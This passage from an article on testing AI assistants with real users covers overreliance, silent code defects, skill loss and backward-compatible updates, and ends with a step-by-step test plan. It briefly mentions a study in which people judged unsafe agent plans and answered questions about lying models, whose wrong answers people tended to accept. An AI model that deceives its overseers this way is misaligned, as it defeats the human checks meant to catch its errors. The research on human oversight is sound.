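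A person can also make both mistakes, as Ben did when he accepted 80% of the wrong answers and rejected 17.5% of the right ones. Making him more trusting would reduce his unnecessary rejections but lead him to accept more wrong answers, and making him more suspicious would do the opposite. He needs help telling right answers from wrong ones. Of the interventions in these studies, only the combination of payment and feedback used by Shaw and Nave is known to have improved both rates in real people. An average gain of 21 points doesn't rule out such mistakes, since the average can include people who did worse because of the AI.

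The remedy for double counting would be to show users where the advice comes from. The MIT news article *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes a radiologist who takes an AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. It suggests that the interface could display the AI's uncertainty and prompt the radiologist to consult other sources. A coding assistant could simply tell the programmer that it has read only the error message and hasn't inspected the machine. The MIT group hasn't tested either kind of message on users.

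## Finding design faults that ordinary tests miss

A team that added such a message to its assistant would probably check average accuracy, speed and user satisfaction. All three can stay the same or improve while the assistant becomes more dangerous to work with. Model checking doesn't cover what people do with the assistant's answers, so the team has to test with people to find these faults, but ordinary tests can miss them in several ways.

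### Gains and losses that cancel out

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Sampura Research, draws on 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, an Anthropic model, with a reason for each. In a third condition, Google's Gemini split the question into parts, suggested answers to the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table shows how often the most common answer among three people was correct, without AI help and with it.

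| Kind of help | All questions | Questions the model got wrong | Questions the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Question split into parts (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Sonnet answered 65.3% of the questions correctly by itself. With its help, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points on those questions and fell by 16.1 points on the others. The rise added 4.8 points to their overall accuracy and the fall took away 5.6, so the average dropped by only 0.8 points even though people caught far fewer of Sonnet's errors. That is a bad result if the person is there to catch errors. On one set of unsafe plans, people recognised the danger 89.7% of the time alone, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's, though with help they got better at recognising safe plans.

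Offering alternatives didn't solve the problem. On questions about lying models, Sonnet sometimes preferred a wrong answer when the right one was also on its list. In those cases, only 11% of the people who chose from the list picked the right answer, even though the answers appeared in random order and nothing showed which one Sonnet preferred.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and can't establish that they assigned people at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part. They also used a separate run of the model, not the advice each person saw, to judge whether it was wrong. But the fall occurred with both kinds of help, and it agrees with the randomised puzzle experiment by Shaw and Nave, in which people given wrong answers by the assistant did worse than they would have alone.

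To find this fault, a team has to compare people with and without the assistant on the questions that the assistant gets wrong.

### People whom the average hides

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes a study in which non-experts and primary care clinicians diagnosed skin diseases from images. AI help generally made both groups more accurate, but the non-experts improved largely because they deferred to the AI. They trusted a language model's explanations, right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Wrong advice didn't mislead the clinicians, who did best when they saw only the AI's prediction.

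A team that tested this product only on clinicians could conclude that wrong explanations do little harm, then release it to the public. Reporting one average for a mixed group wouldn't help much, because the clinicians' good judgement would partly hide the non-experts' deference. The team has to give both groups wrong advice, with and without explanations, and report the results separately.

Professional training doesn't always prevent people from accepting an AI system's mistakes. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes studies in which nurses didn't reliably recognise wrong predictions from an AI system. The article attributes this to a change in how the nurses thought about patients, not to lack of effort. In an experiment with over 1,300 teachers, reported in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, teachers were less likely to correct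 an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system had given it. A realistic test should therefore tell people where the advice comes from, as the product will.

Results also vary within a profession. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that adding explanations to an AI system's predictions raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Some of the 20 probably got worse by chance, since scores vary between sets of images. Testing the same people again would show whether explanations consistently harm some of them. Because average accuracy rose, the primary care result doesn't justify removing explanations for every expert.

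### Mistakes that pass every check

Suppose the assistant fixes the "module not found" error by switching the programmer to the other environment, where an old version of the package calculates one result incorrectly. The program now runs, so the programmer is satisfied, and a test that checks only whether it runs will pass.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice such silent defects. Thirty-six people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was wrong but passed the built-in checks, which the instructions said covered only basic functions. In one of these, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should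 be zero.

People usually did check the code, but often in ways that couldn't reveal the defect:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the built-in checks | 65 |
| Checked something related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects without a targeted check, for a total of 28. The defect remained in 43 tasks, and in 34 of these, people rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The tasks with missed defects also took about half as long, an average of 5.8 minutes compared with 10.8, though part of the extra time presumably went into repairing the defects people found. A team that measured speed and confidence would therefore have counted many failures as good results.

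Participants succeeded on 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Nearly everyone made extra checks in both rounds, but in the second their checks were more often relevant and they interpreted the results better. By then they had seen their first-round results, and one participant suspected a trap. The second-round figure may therefore overstate how well people would do in ordinary work, where they aren't told that the last three answers contained a mistake.

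The order of the tasks may matter too. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, people fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. With one correct task in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a test with many errors close together can make people seem more careful than they are.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a team should plant several kinds of defect. It should also record what people checked, since someone who never looked at the evidence needs different help from someone who misread it.

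### Harm that appears after the test

Loss of skill doesn't show up in speed or completed tasks while the assistant is available. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) makes a general case for judging people and AI over a whole series of interactions, because a reply that users like now can make them rely on the system too much later.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. One group solved problems with GPT-5, which already had the answers, while the other worked without AI. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. People could skip a problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

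| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI help / without AI throughout | Skipped: after AI help / without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the difference. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but those with AI could pass this test by copying answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it. In the second experiment, they selected people by their performance before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

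In that experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems. Those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. This difference is a reason to test an assistant that gives hints, but it doesn't prove that hints are safer, because people chose how to use the AI.

It is also too early to say that the AI took away a skill, because the group without AI had just practised on 11 similar problems and the others may only have missed that practice. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so they don't know whether the difference would last a day. A useful test for the programmer would be to solve a new environment problem a week later without the assistant. A comparison group that had solved the earlier problems alone would show whether the assistant had made a difference.

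A later session can also reveal benefits. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 people estimated probabilities for images, first with feedback on the correct answer, then with an AI system's predictions, and finally with neither. Predictions are well calibrated when events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. People's calibration improved with a miscalibrated AI. A team that checked only the AI's calibration would have missed this improvement.

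### Updates that break a correct mental model

Suppose the programmer has learned over months that the assistant always checks the active environment before installing anything. A new version completes more tasks overall but skips this check. The programmer's mental model was correct until the update, but now it leads them to trust the assistant to make a check it no longer makes.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, illustrate this problem with the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and the doctor has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98% but introduces errors on elderly patients.

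They propose measuring compatibility as follows:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

A compatibility score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors, but an update with a slightly lower score can still cause the user to miss more errors. For example, a doctor might use an AI's predictions for 1,000 patients and check them for everyone except the 200 who are elderly. The old version makes 50 errors, none on elderly patients, so she catches them all. The new version makes only 20 errors, but all are on elderly patients, so she misses every one, even though the update's compatibility score is 930/950, or 98%.

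Bansal and colleagues also define compatibility with one user's mental model, which requires the new version to make no new errors in cases where that user trusts the system. Testing for this would expose the fault at once. The test needs only a very small formal model of the user, a rule for identifying the cases the user trusts the system to get right.

To test the effect of updates, researchers had people play a game in which they decided whether to accept an AI system's judgement of an object or do the work themselves. Accepting a correct judgement earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and doing the work earned nothing. The system began with 80% accuracy, so someone who accepted everything would on average earn nothing. To make money, people had to learn which objects it got wrong. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. People earned more if the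 update introduced no new errors. If it did, they earned less than with no update, because they had to learn the system's weaknesses again.

New errors were common when the researchers retrained simple prediction programs on more data. The new versions were better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised the scores, at first with little loss of accuracy. These programs were far simpler than today's assistants, so the scores are weak evidence about current updates, but the doctor's problem doesn't depend on the technology. More recently, Kong and colleagues showed in theory that a stronger AI can lower a user's accuracy if most of its evidence repeats what the user already knows and the user treats it as independent, an error called correlation neglect.

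After each update, a team should therefore list the tasks that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and give them to people who know the old version well. Testing with new users wouldn't reveal this fault, because they have no habits from the old version to mislead them.

### Remedies can fail too

Explaining an assistant's advice can increase misplaced trust instead of correcting it, because an explanation of a wrong answer also gives the user reasons to believe it. Earlier research cited by Shi and colleagues found that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Satisfaction scores may not reveal this problem, since the non-experts in the dermatology study found vague explanations convincing.

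Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried to make participants more critical of a model that participants knew was usually, but not always, right. In one of their two studies, showing arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but the methods tested had no overall advantage. A team would have to measure accuracy both overall and on the cases where the model was wrong to detect this benefit and any cost elsewhere.

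Another approach is to force people to think, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the assistant's. Shi and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which this reduced overreliance, and recommend testing it on confident but wrong answers. Dissanayake and colleagues cite 2025 work by de Jong and others on a variation that shows only part of an explanation. But the study by Jones and colleagues showed that asking first doesn't always work.

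Forced reflection also slows people down when the assistant is right, and repeated checking can tire them. Extra time doesn't always improve accuracy. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people often took much longer with help but did no better.

Another problem with reminders such as "Have you checked this?" is that most users could probably answer yes. In the silent-defect study, people had already done some extra checking in over 90% of the tasks. It would be more useful to name a requirement that the built-in checks didn't cover, such as refunds, and ask the user to try a case. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest highlighting untested requirements but haven't tried it. Highlighting would work only if the software could identify which requirements were untested, and users might assume that everything else was safe.

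### A test plan

According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the US Transportation Security Administration adds fictitious weapons to airport screeners' live X-ray images to measure how often the screeners notice them. A team can similarly plant errors in its assistant's work, using copies of files and accounts.

1. Write down what counts as an error and as catching one before collecting any results. *One note in three* (2026), a review of medical notes written by AI, found that the share of notes flagged as faulty rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed.
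2. Prepare each task in three versions: one with correct advice, one with a silent error and one with a visible failure. Base the errors on ones the assistant has really made, and include some actions that would be hard to undo. Put several correct tasks between errors. Tell participants beforehand that some answers may be wrong, but not which.
3. Give everyone a short test without the assistant, then assign them at random to work alone, with the assistant, or with the assistant and a proposed remedy. Recruit enough beginners and experts to analyse them separately.
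4. For each group, report how many wrong answers people caught and how many right answers they rejected, along with time, confidence and what they checked. Compare these results with the same tasks done alone.
5. About a week later, give everyone new tasks of the same kind without the assistant. Record how many they solve and how many they give up on.
6. Repeat the test after every update, with experienced users of the old version. Include the tasks that only the old version got right, and announce the update exactly as the real release will.

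The number of wrong answers matters more than the total number of tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of errors caught from 36.7% to 20.6%, a team needs about 120 wrong answers in each condition, or more if the same people judge several of them. An assistant that is wrong 5% of the time would produce that many in about 2,400 ordinary tasks. By the same calculation, detecting the 0.8-point fall in overall accuracy would take nearly 58,000 tasks in each condition. A small team could start with one user group and one remedy.

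Mistakes in handling the data can create or hide an effect. Shi and colleagues at first included older answers in the results for people working alone. Each question in one set then had about seven answers instead of three, which made the group's most common answer more accurate and reversed the apparent effect of AI help. On another set, their software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but only 0.08% of the answers given with Gemini's help. Teams should check the number of people per question and the share of discarded answers in every condition before comparing accuracy.

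*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) lists six kinds of risk. This plan covers misplaced trust and loss of ability, and the earlier tests with mistaken requests cover misunderstood goals. That leaves mental effort, anxiety about AI and unclear responsibility. Participants can rate effort and strain after each session, but a short test can't show how months of work with the assistant will affect them. Responsibility needs a decision before release about who must act when a user misses an error, and whether that person has the time and authority to stop the assistant.
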